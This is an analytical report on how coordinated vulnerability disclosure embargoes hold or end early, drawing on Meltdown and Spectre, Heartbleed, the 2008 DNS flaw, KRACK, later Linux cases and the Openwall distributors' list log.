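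The next morning, a researcher known as brainsmoke, who had not agreed to the embargo, used the rumours as a guide to build a working attack and posted a screenshot. Brainsmoke had presented related work at a conference in Leipzig on 28 December. Google then told the other parties that the embargo would end that day, 3 January, at 2 p.m. Pacific time. In *Behind the Speculative Curtain* (2018), Black Hat's announcement for a later panel, the speakers recalled going from seven days' notice to less than 24 hours.

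### A leak or an inference?

Outsiders inferred the information from a fix. Intel told Congress that it had "leaked", which is a less accurate description because it suggests an insider gave it away. Corbet had recognised an urgent security patch six days before Lendacky wrote his message, and brainsmoke built the attack from public material. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* also attributes the change of date to experts who noticed what the operating system developers were preparing.

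Lendacky's message is harder to classify. It could reasonably be called a participant leak, because he worked for a company inside the embargo and revealed something outsiders did not know. But he was commenting on a public patch, and he revealed so much because he had to justify an exception to it. If the developers had been working in private, he could have made the same argument to the same people without revealing anything to outsiders. The patch also gave AMD a commercial reason to speak, because it would have slowed processors that AMD considered safe. Other embargoes could have the same weakness whenever a fix significantly hurts performance and some vendors do not need it.

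Independent discovery came close to ending the embargo too. The Graz team finished its own attack on 3 December and reported it to Intel. Nine days later, Intel replied that it already knew and gave the team a publication date. Paul Kocher, one of the discoverers of Spectre, called it "a crazy coincidence" that several groups found the flaws within a few months of each other (Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*). The embargo held because the finders agreed to wait. If the Graz team had published when it finished, the flaws would have become public a month before The Register's article.

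### The cost of six days

The embargo lasted 97% of the time its participants wanted. Doerr said he was shocked that it had held for so long with thousands of people involved. Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards on disclosure, told The Verge that it was "probably the best that could have been done". Manion judged the process "reasonably successful", though he thought the vendors had focused too much on preventing a leak and that a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

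Shared cloud servers, the systems most at risk, were also fairly well protected on the day. Amazon announced on 3 January that all but a small single-digit percentage of its instances, the virtual machines it rents out, were already protected (Fortune (2018)).

Others were not ready. Puranik said many engineers were still testing patches that they had expected to release on 9 January. Google had planned to publish the code for Retpoline, a defence against one form of Spectre, with the announcement, but it came out a day late, partly because of the disorder. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the researchers' websites went live. In its first advisory, it recommended replacing processors, which was technically correct but almost useless, and it took several days to recommend installing patches instead. Six more days of secrecy would not have prevented that mistake if CERT/CC had still not been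 told about the flaws in advance.

The faulty updates did more damage. Manion listed Intel microcode that made computers unstable, a Windows update that stopped some AMD machines from starting, and another that let any user of Windows 7 read the kernel's memory, which was worse than the problem it was meant to fix. He blamed the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, a lack of time to prepare.

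The early end did not cause all of this. Intel had given other companies its first Spectre microcode, including updates for Broadwell and Haswell processors, on 24 December. It withdrew those two updates later in January, after customers reported unexpected restarts. Intel had therefore finished the faulty code well before the flaws became public, and keeping to 9 January would probably have made little difference. Most users would not have had complete protection on that date either. Some time after mid-February, Microsoft was still reporting that microcode updates were not broadly available (Microsoft's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown security updates for Windows devices*).

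There is no evidence that anyone used the flaws in an attack, according to CyberScoop's *Jolted by Meltdown and Spectre, Intel aims to accelerate patching process*. But Kim told the Senate that Arm could not detect whether anyone had exploited them, so attacks during the embargo could have gone unnoticed.

The companies' descriptions also made the embargo look more successful than it was. Intel wrote that significant mitigations were "available and in place" when the news broke. The congressional committees objected that a patch protects users only once they install it, and that testing it first can take weeks or months. CERT/CC agreed, but replied that privately telling everyone affected is impractical. Even if the embargo had held until 9 January, most users would therefore still have had to test and install the patches.

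### Estimating risk from one embargo

One embargo is too little data to estimate a hazard rate precisely. If the rate was constant, a single early end on day 216 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from about 0.01% to 1.7% a day. About 3% of 222-day embargoes would end early at the lowest rate in that range, and about 98% at the highest.

The rate was almost certainly not constant. The embargo went five months without public clues, then ended 16 days after Torvalds merged the December patch and eight days after Lendacky's message. That timing suggests the public code mattered more than the number of people or the length of the embargo. But Red Hat and the computer makers had joined less than three weeks before the merge, so the number of insiders was growing just as the fix became visible. One case is not enough to separate the two effects.

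The apparent absence of a deliberate leak is not very informative either. If 50 organisations had known for all 216 days, the chance of a leak would have been only 11% at CERT/CC's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 per party over 90 days. If the same rate applied to individuals, and 2,000 of them had known for just the last 35 days, the chance would have been 54%, and no leak would still have been an unsurprising result.

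Manion told the Senate that he knew of "a few" leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had privately notified, across tens of thousands of cases in 30 years. That is well below one leak per 1,000 cases, so CERT/CC's illustrative per-party rate may be too pessimistic. However, many of those cases involved a single vendor, and Manion could count only the leaks he knew about.

Meltdown and Spectre show that dozens of competing companies can keep a serious flaw from becoming public for more than half a year. But a famous case is a poor guide to how often they would succeed, because an embargo that ends quietly on time gets less attention and no congressional hearings.

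### Private development and later processor flaws

Linux's developers later added a procedure for hardware flaws, *Embargoed hardware issues*, to the kernel's documentation. It closes the route by which this secret leaked. A small security team sets up an encrypted mailing list for each flaw and chooses the developers who need to know. Those developers write and review the fix on the list and keep it in a private code repository until the agreed time. The company that reports the flaw should provide a list of everyone else it has told or plans to tell. If the developers want to add an outside expert, the company has five working days to object.

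The developers don't sign non-disclosure agreements, but each promises to keep the secret. Anyone who breaks that promise loses access to the current case and to future ones, which is harsher than CERT/CC recommends. The embargo should last only as long as the fixes require, and the procedure discourages extending it to suit the date of a conference talk. Each large vendor also names someone who can explain the process to its staff, such as Tom Lendacky at AMD.

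In October 2023 the kernel developer Kees Cook tightened the rules, citing "repeated misunderstanding" of the list's purpose (Cook (2023)). Members must not discuss a flaw anywhere else, and they may not use shared systems, such as an employer's automated build machines, to work on the patches. The list also gives no one early access to finished fixes.

These rules would probably have prevented the clues of December 2017, but they also mean that fewer people review the code and developers have fewer machines to test it on. This matters because faulty patches did much of the documented harm in the Meltdown case. Companies that don't help write the fix also receive it at the same time as attackers.

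CERT/CC drew a different lesson, about communication among vendors. Tyzenhaus (2018), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, argued that passing every message through a central coordinator does not scale, and proposed a shared private space where vendors could talk directly and newcomers could read the whole discussion. Microsoft had told Congress much the same. A shared space might have saved Google's response team the 45 days it lost. But one careless member could expose everything in it, and Robinson thought some participants could do their work without the full details.

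Arm changed its practice within months. Kim testified that when a fourth variant emerged in 2018, Arm told the US government before publication and gave affected partners that use its finished designs about a month's notice. Such partners had learned of the first three variants only in January, the month they were published.

It is harder to establish whether later embargoes held. Judging those on L1TF, MDS and Downfall, all later flaws in Intel processors, requires both the planned and the actual publication dates. The kernel documentation mentions L1TF but gives neither date for any of the three, and Kim gave no planned date for the fourth variant. The kernel developers write in the documentation that the Linux community has handled hardware flaws successfully, but this is their own assessment, and they give no count of embargoes kept and broken.

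## Heartbleed and other embargoes, broken and kept

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, became public on 7 April 2014, two days before the planned date. Only about a dozen organisations are known to have heard about it in advance, whereas Meltdown and Spectre involved dozens.

Two computers with an encrypted connection can send each other a short "heartbeat" message to check that the other is still there, and the receiver sends the same text back. The message includes a figure for its own length, which OpenSSL did not check. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to the message in the server's memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key. A simple length check fixed the flaw. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the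 encrypted sites among the million most popular had been vulnerable.

### Who heard about Heartbleed, and when

Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw in March 2014. Google had a patch by 21 March and told OpenSSL on 1 April. Mark Cox of OpenSSL recalled that Google also said it had "notified some infrastructure providers under embargo", without naming them (Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*). One was probably CloudFlare, which carries traffic for many websites and had patched its servers on 31 March, the day before Google told OpenSSL. Akamai, a similar company, patched on 4 April and credited someone in the "OpenSSL community" for alerting it. Facebook also had advance notice but would not say from whom.

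The distributors who ship OpenSSL to most of its users were told last. At 06:10 UTC on 7 April, Red Hat wrote to the Linux distributors' private mailing list. According to a timeline that Danen (2014), of Red Hat's security team, helped to correct, the email gave no details but offered them privately to anyone who asked. Disclosure was planned for 9 April, but SUSE, Debian, FreeBSD and ALT Linux ended up with less than a day's notice. Ubuntu, Gentoo, Cisco, Juniper, Yahoo, Twitter and Amazon's cloud business had none.

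People judged this very differently. In *Staying ahead of OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, Sullivan told CloudFlare's customers that it was a successful example of responsible disclosure, while eWeek called the process broken. Willy Susilo, a computer scientist at the University of Wollongong, thought it unethical of Google to tell its friends before it told OpenSSL. The security analyst Patrick Gray found it perfectly reasonable for Google to fix its own servers first, and pointed out that the flaw had already existed for two years.

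Meanwhile, Codenomicon, a Finnish company that makes security testing tools, also found the flaw, on the morning of 3 April, Finnish time, while developing new features. That afternoon it told only NCSC-FI, Finland's national cyber security centre, as Eronen (2014), who worked at the centre, later wrote on a public mailing list. *Heartbleed*, a set of slides by Eronen's colleague Sovanto (2014), describes what the centre did next. By 02:45 the following morning it had extracted a private key in its tests. It then planned to list the affected vendors, tell OpenSSL, then tell the vendors, and tell the Linux distributors a few days before publication.

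For four days, two groups prepared to disclose the same flaw without knowing about each other. The Finnish report reached OpenSSL at 18:19 Finnish time on 7 April. OpenSSL released the fixed version about two and a half hours later without telling NCSC-FI, which found out when someone from Codenomicon phoned.

### Why OpenSSL did not wait

Kurt Seifried of Red Hat guessed the reasoning the next day, in a message that Perez (2014), of Debian, quoted in his reply. He suggested that if two groups had found the flaw independently and could both demonstrate it, attackers had probably found it too, so it was better to tell everyone at once. He added that there might be other factors he didn't know about.

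According to Sovanto, OpenSSL already suspected that someone was leaking the flaw to third parties before it received the second report, from Finland. The suspicion may have had a fairly innocent source, because CloudFlare and Akamai both knew about the flaw and OpenSSL said it had told neither. Either way, the second report led OpenSSL to end the Heartbleed embargo early, so the main cause was independent discovery, and the suspected leak by a participant was secondary.

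Eronen thought OpenSSL should have kept the secret, since many websites would then have patched before publication, though he accepted that telling more people would have made a leak more likely. As a middle course, he suggested warning vendors that something major was coming on 7 April. When a second party finds the same flaw, CERT/CC advises considering an earlier date. OpenSSL did this, but it didn't warn the distributors of the change.

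The distributors got less than 12 hours' notice instead of two days, and Debian's team rushed to build updates on Monday evening. A scan 22 hours after publication found 630 vulnerable sites among the 10,000 most popular. The 100 most popular sites were all safe within 48 hours, but 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable then. Two more days of secrecy would have given distributors time to prepare their packages, but most site owners would still have had to install them after the announcement, while attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

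Some evidence suggests that attackers were not using the flaw widely before it was published. Codenomicon built decoy servers to record attacks. These ran in Finland from 4 April, eventually across 2,000 to 3,000 internet addresses, and the first hits came at about 23:00 on 7 April, two hours after publication. Durumeric and colleagues searched traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before publication, but attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards. Both methods could have missed an attacker who chose targets carefully. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pointed to one possible attack in November 2013, and Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied.

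Twelve organisations are known to have had the details before publication: Google, OpenSSL, CloudFlare, Akamai, Facebook, Red Hat, four other distributors, Codenomicon and NCSC-FI. At CERT/CC's illustrative rate of 1 in 1,000 per party, the chance of a leak would be 1.2%. Google never published its list of who it told, so the real number of parties was probably higher, but the embargo was still small and selective. Making it smaller wouldn't have helped, because Codenomicon would have found the flaw whether or not Google had told Akamai.

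### The DNS flaw of 2008

A much larger group had kept a comparable secret six years earlier. The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky worked out how to make DNS servers store false addresses, which would let an attacker redirect web traffic and email.

When a server looks up an address, it accepts the first reply that carries the right transaction number, one of about 65,000. An attacker who sends forged replies has to guess that number before the real reply arrives. The server then stores the answer for a while, so an attacker who fails normally has to wait before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by asking for a series of names that didn't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name gave him another chance to guess, and each forged reply could include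 a false address for the whole of example.com. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds.

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so it affected nearly everyone who made DNS software. Kaminsky and Paul Vixie, whose organisation maintained the most common DNS server, called a secret meeting at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March. Some people flew there without knowing what the problem was, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). The group agreed on a fix and a joint release, which took place on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting.

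CERT/CC (2008) published a list of 91 vendors with its advisory, including the dates on which it notified most of them. It told Microsoft on 14 April, 35 more vendors on 21 April and another 32 on 5 May. By 3 July it had told 79 of the 91. Sophos' *Dan Kaminsky Strikes Again With DNS Vulnerability* said the industry had attempted such a release before, for example with SNMP, but had never really succeeded.

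The fix helped to hide the exact nature of the flaw, which was partly why the group chose it. Each query leaves a server through a numbered port, and many servers always used the same one. The fix made servers choose the port at random, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the transaction number. That raised the number of combinations from about 65,000 to as many as four billion. Researchers had long recommended random ports, and one DNS server, djbdns, had used them for years, so anyone who noticed the change could take it for routine hardening. Juniper's fixed software for some products dates from 23 May, more than six weeks before publication.

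No vendor broke the embargo either. PowerDNS and NLnet Labs, whose current products already had this protection, had known since mid-May and could have gained by advertising it. AMD was in a similar position over Meltdown and did speak up, but to object to a patch that would have slowed its chips, while the DNS fix did PowerDNS no harm. Even OpenBSD, which the NTIA working group later singled out for refusing to wait, had known since 5 May and committed its patch the day after publication.

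### Thirteen days for the details

Kaminsky wanted a second period of secrecy after the fix was released. He asked researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days, so that companies could install the fix before he explained the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August. But the details came out on 21 July.

Several researchers doubted that Kaminsky had found anything new. He described the flaw on a conference call to two of the sceptics, Thomas Ptacek of the firm Matasano Security and Dino Dai Zovi, and convinced them both. Halvar Flake, a German researcher who had not been on the call, then read some introductory material on DNS and published a guess. Matasano's blog promptly published a full explanation. The firm took it down, but automatic feeds had already copied it. *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008), a message posted that day, describes Flake's guess as close but incomplete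 and suggests that Matasano supplied the rest, possibly by accident.

Ptacek apologised. Flake did not, and *Major DNS flaw revealed* (Nichols, 2008) quotes his argument that silence was "not buying anybody time", because it could only help if attackers couldn't work out the flaw themselves. Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, also blamed the attempt to contain the information. Flake was right that a capable attacker could have made the same guess, but the silence had probably been slowing down at least the attackers who depend on other people's code. Working attack code appeared in Metasploit, a public testing toolkit, within days of the leak, and an attack on AT&T's servers followed soon afterwards. In early August, between 30% and 40% of name servers were still unpatched.

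About 80 vendors had kept the secret for 99 days, but it lasted only 13 more after the announcement. Kaminsky had let in only a few more researchers, but everyone in the field now knew that DNS had a serious flaw and could examine the fix. Flake's guess also made a leak by Matasano more likely, since confirming what an outsider has nearly worked out must feel less like a betrayal than revealing it. The secret therefore came out through both an outsider's inference and a participant's leak, and without the guess there might have been no leak that day.

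### KRACK and the early OpenBSD patch

KRACK was another flaw in a shared standard, WPA2, the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi connections. An attacker within range could make a device reuse an encryption key meant to be used only once, and then decrypt some of its traffic. Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at the University of Leuven, began notifying vendors in mid-July 2017 and planned to publish in August. As he realised how many products were affected, he began working with industry organisations and postponed publication, according to Bekker (2017).

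CERT/CC notified vendors broadly on 28 August, and publication followed as planned on 16 October. CERT/CC (2017) lists 183 vendors. Many were notified between 28 and 30 August, some only in October, and others have no notification date, so the embargo included somewhat fewer than 183 vendors but was still one of the largest on record.

OpenBSD was among the first to be told, on 15 July, and released its patch on 30 August, 47 days before publication. Vanhoef said he had let OpenBSD patch silently as a compromise when the embargo was extended, and that he regretted it. Fichtner (2017) replied on a BSD users' mailing list that this was hardly a compromise, since the original deadline had been the end of August. Vanhoef decided to notify OpenBSD closer to the end of future embargoes, which is how CERT/CC suggests handling a vendor that won't wait.

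The patch could have exposed everyone else, but the flaw did not become public until October. Perhaps few people read OpenBSD's wireless code closely, or those who did took the change for an ordinary bug fix, or someone understood it and said nothing.

Some vendors were still not ready after the extra weeks. ZyXEL, which makes home routers, was still working on fixes three days before publication, and Asus was still working on them two days after it. Apple fixed iPhones in a later release, iOS 11.1.

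The KRACK and DNS embargoes shared some features that probably helped them hold. In both cases, a few people settled the technical questions before most vendors were told. The wide phase was also much shorter than the whole embargo, at 49 days for KRACK and 64 to 78 days for most of the DNS vendors. And nobody was developing an urgent, conspicuous fix in public, as Linux's developers were during the Meltdown embargo. These explanations are made in hindsight, though, and other embargoes with the same features may have failed.

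### Early ends through mistakes

An embargo can also fail because one participant publishes too soon. LogoFAIL was a set of flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo when a computer starts. Disclosure was planned for 6 December 2023, but Phoenix Technologies, one of the firms that write this code, published its own advisory on 28 November and later removed it. *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, a blog post by jericho, who has long chronicled software flaws, treats the early publication as a mistake.

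The finder can make such a slip too. On 20 and 21 October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, sent six reports of Linux flaws to public mailing lists as well as to the maintainers (Mascellino (2026), in *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public*). One of the flaws, which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine, now had a public exploit and no finished fix. Several of the other flaws had no fix in any released kernel, although only the title of the report was public for one of them. By 24 October nobody had reported an attack.

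It is unclear whether the Zero Day Initiative meant to use public lists, and it had published no planned date, so this may not count as a broken embargo. It still shows that keeping the group small gives little protection against a message sent to the wrong address. The six flaws became public together, so counting them as six independent failures would exaggerate how often such mistakes happen.

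In September 2024, Simone Margaritelli published flaws in CUPS, the printing system on most Linux computers, before the date he had agreed with the developers. He said that a report he had shared only through CERT/CC's coordination platform had appeared online. If so, this was a participant leak, but he had also spent several days on social media describing a severe, unnamed flaw in Linux, the kind of teasing CERT/CC warns against.

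### Comparing the cases

The table counts each embargo from the first outside notice where the date is known. The exception is the DNS embargo, which it counts from the meeting at Microsoft, with the second phase starting when the fix was released. For Heartbleed, it counts from 1 April, when Google told OpenSSL. Counted from Red Hat's email to the distributors, the embargo was planned to last two days and ended in less than half a day. Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw, became public in May 2026 after an outsider understood its fix.

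| Case | Parties told | Days planned | Days kept | Route of the early end | Fixes ready at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw, until the joint fix (2008) | 79 vendors through CERT/CC | 99 | 99 | None | Main DNS software yes, some vendors no |
| DNS flaw, details (2008) | Unknown | 29 | 13 | Outsider's guess, then participant leak | Yes, but many servers unpatched |
| Heartbleed (2014) | At least 12 | 8 | 6 | Independent discovery, plus a suspected leak | OpenSSL yes, many distributors no |
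| KRACK (2017) | Up to 183 vendors | 94, after an extension | 94 | None | Some vendors |
| Meltdown and Spectre (2018) | Dozens of organisations | 222, after extensions | 216 | Inference from a fix | Large cloud providers mostly, many others no |
| LogoFAIL (2023) | Unknown | Unknown | 8 fewer than planned | Participant leak, by mistake | Unknown |
| Dirty Frag (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | 5 fewer than planned | Inference from a fix | Partly |
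| Zero Day Initiative's Linux reports (2026) | Finder and maintainers | No published date | None | Reports sent to public lists | Several flaws had none |

Taken at face value, the table contradicts the idea that more parties mean more leaks. The two embargoes with the largest known numbers of vendors held, while the Heartbleed embargo failed with about a dozen parties. But eight rows are too few to show that more parties mean fewer leaks, and even the best-documented success is weak evidence.

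By CERT/CC's dates, vendors held the DNS secret for a total of 5,296 vendor-days. At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate of 1 in 90,000 per vendor per day, the chance of a leak over that time is about 6%, so the embargo was likely to hold. It would also have been fairly likely to hold at much higher rates. The chance of no leak would fall to 5% only if each vendor had about a 5% chance of leaking in 90 days, which is 50 times CERT/CC's rate. The DNS embargo can therefore rule out only rates above that level.

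### Leaks that no table records

Microsoft's partner programme, MAPP, gives security companies technical details of flaws shortly before the fixes appear, so their products can detect attacks from the first day. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after attack code for a Windows flaw appeared online. Microsoft also investigated whether the programme had leaked details of flaws in Exchange, its email server, in 2021 and in SharePoint, its document-sharing system, in 2025. Suspicion in those two cases rested largely on timing, because attacks had begun or multiplied soon after members received the details.

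Gray had MAPP in mind in 2014 when he said that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". MAPP is probably the best example for those who think large groups can't keep secrets, since it has many members and has come under suspicion more than once. But Microsoft publishes fixes every month, so three incidents between 2012 and 2025 come from more than 150 rounds of advance notice. If those were the only leaks, about one round in 50 leaked. There may have been others that nobody detected.

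The embargo on HTTP/2 Rapid Reset held until Google, Amazon and Cloudflare announced the flaw together, as planned, on 10 October 2023. The flaw let attackers overwhelm web servers by opening requests and immediately cancelling them. The companies knew about it because attackers had been using it against them since August. Secrecy could not keep the flaw from those attackers, but it could limit how many others used it, and it gave other vendors time to prepare.

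### How cases get into the record

Failed embargoes make news. In the week of the Zero Day Initiative's reports, *Infosecurity Magazine*, which covered them, also ran a story about PHP flaws that had leaked before their patches were due. An embargo that ends on time usually leads to an ordinary security advisory that doesn't mention the embargo.

Suppose there are 1,000 wide embargoes and 1,000 narrow ones, and 5% of each kind end early, so width makes no difference. Reporters mention 2% of the embargoes that hold. They cover 80% of the wide failures, because those affect famous products, but only 20% of the narrow ones. The published cases will then include 40 failures and 19 successes among the wide embargoes, and 10 failures and 19 successes among the narrow ones. Wide embargoes will appear to fail 68% of the time and narrow ones 34%, when the true rate for both is 5%. The difference between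 them comes entirely from the reporting. These figures are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so nobody can correct the published record for uneven coverage.

In arguing that embargoes no longer work, jericho lists seven embargo breaks, of which perhaps four fit the definition of an early end. Besides LogoFAIL, Meltdown and Dirty Frag, the list includes KRACK, because of OpenBSD's patch, although the flaw remained unpublished until the planned date. It also includes Data Bounce, a flaw in Intel processors, but that embargo was kept: the researchers published on the agreed date after Intel had declined to fix the flaw. Another entry is a Dell fix linked to an AMD bulletin. jericho could not tell whether this revealed an AMD flaw early or was a labelling error. The last is SegmentSmack, a 2018 flaw in how Linux handles network traffic. jericho counts it as a break among several vendors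 but doesn't give dates or the number of parties involved, so it has no row in the table.

Counts of the parties told are even scarcer. CERT/CC published vendor lists for the DNS flaw and KRACK, but Google would not say whom it had told about Heartbleed, and Akamai withdrew its first account of who had informed the company. The counts therefore come mostly from embargoes with an experienced coordinator, which may be better run than the rest. Claburn (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat*, puts the DNS group at more than 80 vendors, close to CERT/CC's figure, but neither figure shows how many people at each vendor knew.

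The number of parties also depends on how long the embargo lasts. Coordinators add vendors in stages, so an embargo that collapses in its first week is recorded as small. Heartbleed's embargo was small partly because it ended early. NCSC-FI expected a long list of affected vendors and had hardly begun to contact them when OpenSSL published. KRACK could reach nearly 183 vendors only because nobody had revealed it during the six weeks before CERT/CC's broad notice. This pattern makes wide embargoes look safer than they are, while the attention paid to famous failures makes them look more dangerous, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

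The effect of an embargo's length is also hard to isolate. Meltdown, KRACK and the DNS flaw each involved many vendors and lasted at least three months, so even if all three embargoes had failed, we couldn't tell whether the number of vendors or the number of days was to blame. Separating the two would require embargoes with many parties and a short deadline, and others with few parties and a long one. Heartbleed's embargo was small and short, and the other rows lack the numbers needed for the comparison.

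### The timing of early ends

Comparing different periods of the same embargo avoids some of these problems, because the flaw and many of the people stay the same. The DNS flaw stayed secret for 99 days among the vendors and then for 13 days after the announcement. The Meltdown embargo went five months without public clues and ended 16 days after Linux's creator merged a conspicuous patch. OpenSSL dropped its planned date within hours of hearing from a second finder. In each case, the risk of an early end rose sharply when outsiders had clues to the flaw, or when the participants learned that an outsider already knew about it.

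That pattern doesn't depend on how often embargoes fail in general, or on exact party counts. It does rest on a handful of cases that people remember partly because they make good stories, and a clear trigger makes a story easier to tell. Still, outsiders played a large part in four of the table's six early ends, and the other two began when a single organisation put something in a public place. More organisations mean more chances of such a mistake, so adding parties adds risk, as CERT/CC's formula implies, even though none of the six early ends needed a large group.

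KRACK is the exception to the pattern, since one fix was public for 47 days without explanation. A quiet patch to a little-used operating system evidently attracts less scrutiny than a rushed change to Linux that slows Intel servers. The danger of a public fix depends on who reads it and how quickly they understand it.

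## The public record of the Linux distributors' list

Unlike news coverage, the records of the Linux distributors' private mailing list include the embargoes that held. Distributors learn of many flaws through the list before the public does, and Openwall, the security project that runs it, later publishes a log of the reports. The log gives the time each report reached the list, the planned disclosure date in the participants' own words, and the time the report appeared on oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software.

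### Members and their duties

There are two private lists. The linux-distros list has 21 member distributions, including Debian, Red Hat, SUSE, Ubuntu and Amazon's version of Linux. The distros list reaches the same 21 and four non-Linux systems, such as FreeBSD. These numbers come from the July 2024 version of Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. The 25 members belong to about 23 organisations, because Google and Oracle each have two.

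More people than that hear about each flaw. *(linux-)distros membership changes* (2012), by the list's founder, known as Solar Designer, lists 38 subscribers from 18 Linux distributions. Red Hat had seven, and most distributions had only one. Subscribers may also tell colleagues who need the information to prepare a fix, if those colleagues accept the same terms.

Members may not share or even hint at what they learn, or ship a fix early without explanation. A member who leaks must tell the finder and the list at once, investigate, and report how far the information spread. Members also divide up tasks, so Amazon, for example, watches public channels for signs of early disclosure, with SUSE as its backup.

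To join the list, a distribution needs users outside its own organisation, at least a year's record of releasing fixes within 10 days of publication, and someone to vouch for it. Solar Designer did not write these criteria down until 2017, when he complained that most of the chores were "everyone's and thus no one's responsibility".

### The 14-day limit and the exception for Linux

An embargo on either list may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. The limit can be this short because Openwall encourages finders to go to the upstream project first and bring the list a fix. Distributors then only need time to package, test and release it. A finder who wants a longer embargo can wait before telling the list, so the log covers only the last stage of many embargoes.

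In January 2012, Solar Designer extended the embargo limit from 14 days to as many as 19 for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, so that publication could fall on a Monday or Tuesday (*distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format*). The fixed limit had "started to fail in practice" because of weekends. Openwall has since returned to 14 days for all reports.

The list also generally treats a flaw as public once its fix is public. This rule has caused more conflict, because Linux kernel developers usually publish a fix without mentioning security and expect others to stay quiet about it for a while. Solar Designer (2022), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel*, described a kernel maintainer who had sent a finder to the list expecting members not to enforce the rule. He listed five ways to respond, from doing nothing to shutting the list down, and disliked them all.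 One was to allow embargoes on kernel flaws whose fixes were already public, which he warned would probably leave most Linux users exposed to flaws that attackers could infer from the kernel's mailing lists and code changes.

Openwall now makes that exception for the kernel and a similar one for less serious flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

### What the log contains

In 2025 the lists received 79 reports, with a mean embargo of 6.95 days. From January to October 2026 they received 139, about twice as many per month, with a mean embargo of 8.62 days and a median of 6.73. The typical length had hardly changed in years. Kristian Fiskerstrand, of the Gentoo distribution, calculated the same mean of 6.95 days for 24 reports from June to October 2017.

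The higher mean in 2026 comes mostly from seven reports that took between 26 and 58 days to reach oss-security. All seven had planned dates within the 14-day limit, but nobody posted them on time. If they had been posted on those dates, the mean would have been 7.1 days. Two of the seven flaws had appeared elsewhere weeks earlier. The longest "embargo" of the year, at 57.65 days, concerned a supposed flaw in the software that starts a computer, and the report reached oss-security under the title "AI slop".

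A report can also cover many flaws. In April 2026 curl's developers sent six reports about six flaws, all for publication on the same day. In October they sent one report covering 24 flaws. In the log, the April batch adds up to 36 embargo-days and the October batch to five, although each was a single embargo. A rate calculated from the log is therefore a rate per report and a poor measure of the risk per flaw.

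Openwall compiles the log by hand, so it can contain errors. Fiskerstrand's first version of the 2017 figures included a 96-day embargo that turned out to be a typing mistake.

### Counting the early ends

An embargo counts here as ending early if the flaw became public at least 24 hours before the agreed date. If that date changed, the count uses the last one the participants had agreed on before anything went wrong. Where the log gives a date but no time, the count uses 00:00 UTC on that day. A public fix alone doesn't count as making the flaw public, because outsiders may not recognise it as a security fix.

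This rule excludes several cases that came close to qualifying. In 2025, details of flaws in the file-copying tool rsync came out 57 minutes early, and details of a Linux networking flaw came out about seven hours early. In 2026, one report about Kata Containers was 32 minutes early and one about the cloud software OpenStack was five minutes early. The finder of a flaw called RefluXFS first proposed publishing no later than 30 July, then settled on 22 July at 16:00 UTC. The flaw was published 47 minutes after that time, so the embargo held.

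Six reports remain, one from 2025 and five from 2026.

| Report | Reached the list | Planned date | Became public | Days until oss-security | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd | 23 December 2025 | 6 January 2026 | 28 December | 4.38 | Unknown |
| Dirty Frag (Linux) | 7 May 2026 | 12 May | 7 May | 0.17 | Inference from a fix |
| ptrace flaw (Linux) | 14 May 2026 | 20 May | 14 May | 0.14 | Inference from a fix |
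| uutils stdbuf | 19 August 2026 | 26 August | By 20 August | 1.03 | Participant leak, by mistake |
| PHP | 19 October 2026 | 22 October | 20 October | 1.96 | Participant leak, according to the PHP Foundation |
| eMudhra certificates | 19 October 2026 | 2 November | 20 October | 0.85 | Unknown |

The two Linux cases are the kind Solar Designer had warned about. Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, sent patches to a public kernel mailing list about a week before telling the distributors, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026). An outsider known as SiCk built an attack from the public fix. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (2026), SiCk denied contact with anyone on the distributors' list and apologised to Kim.

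A week later SiCk again published attacks on a Linux flaw. The flaw let ordinary users take full control of a machine, and the security firm Qualys had reported it to the kernel's security team on 11 May. The team published a fix on 14 May. Qualys' *Logic bug in the Linux kernel's __ptrace_may_access() function* (2026) reports that another researcher then posted a short analysis and SiCk published two working attacks, all on the same day. Qualys also contacted the distributors' list that day, and the distributors told the firm to go public. The list's embargo had lasted less than three and a half hours. Qualys' later account, *CVE-2026-46333* (2026), places the attack shortly after the firm contacted the list. Either way, the fix was public before the distributors heard about the flaw.

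The log lists 17 of the 2026 reports under Linux. Two of those 17 embargoes ended early, compared with three of the other 122. But a public fix often goes unnoticed. In 2025, eight reports reached the list after someone had already posted the fix or discussed the bug in public, in one case 47 days earlier, and all eight embargoes held.

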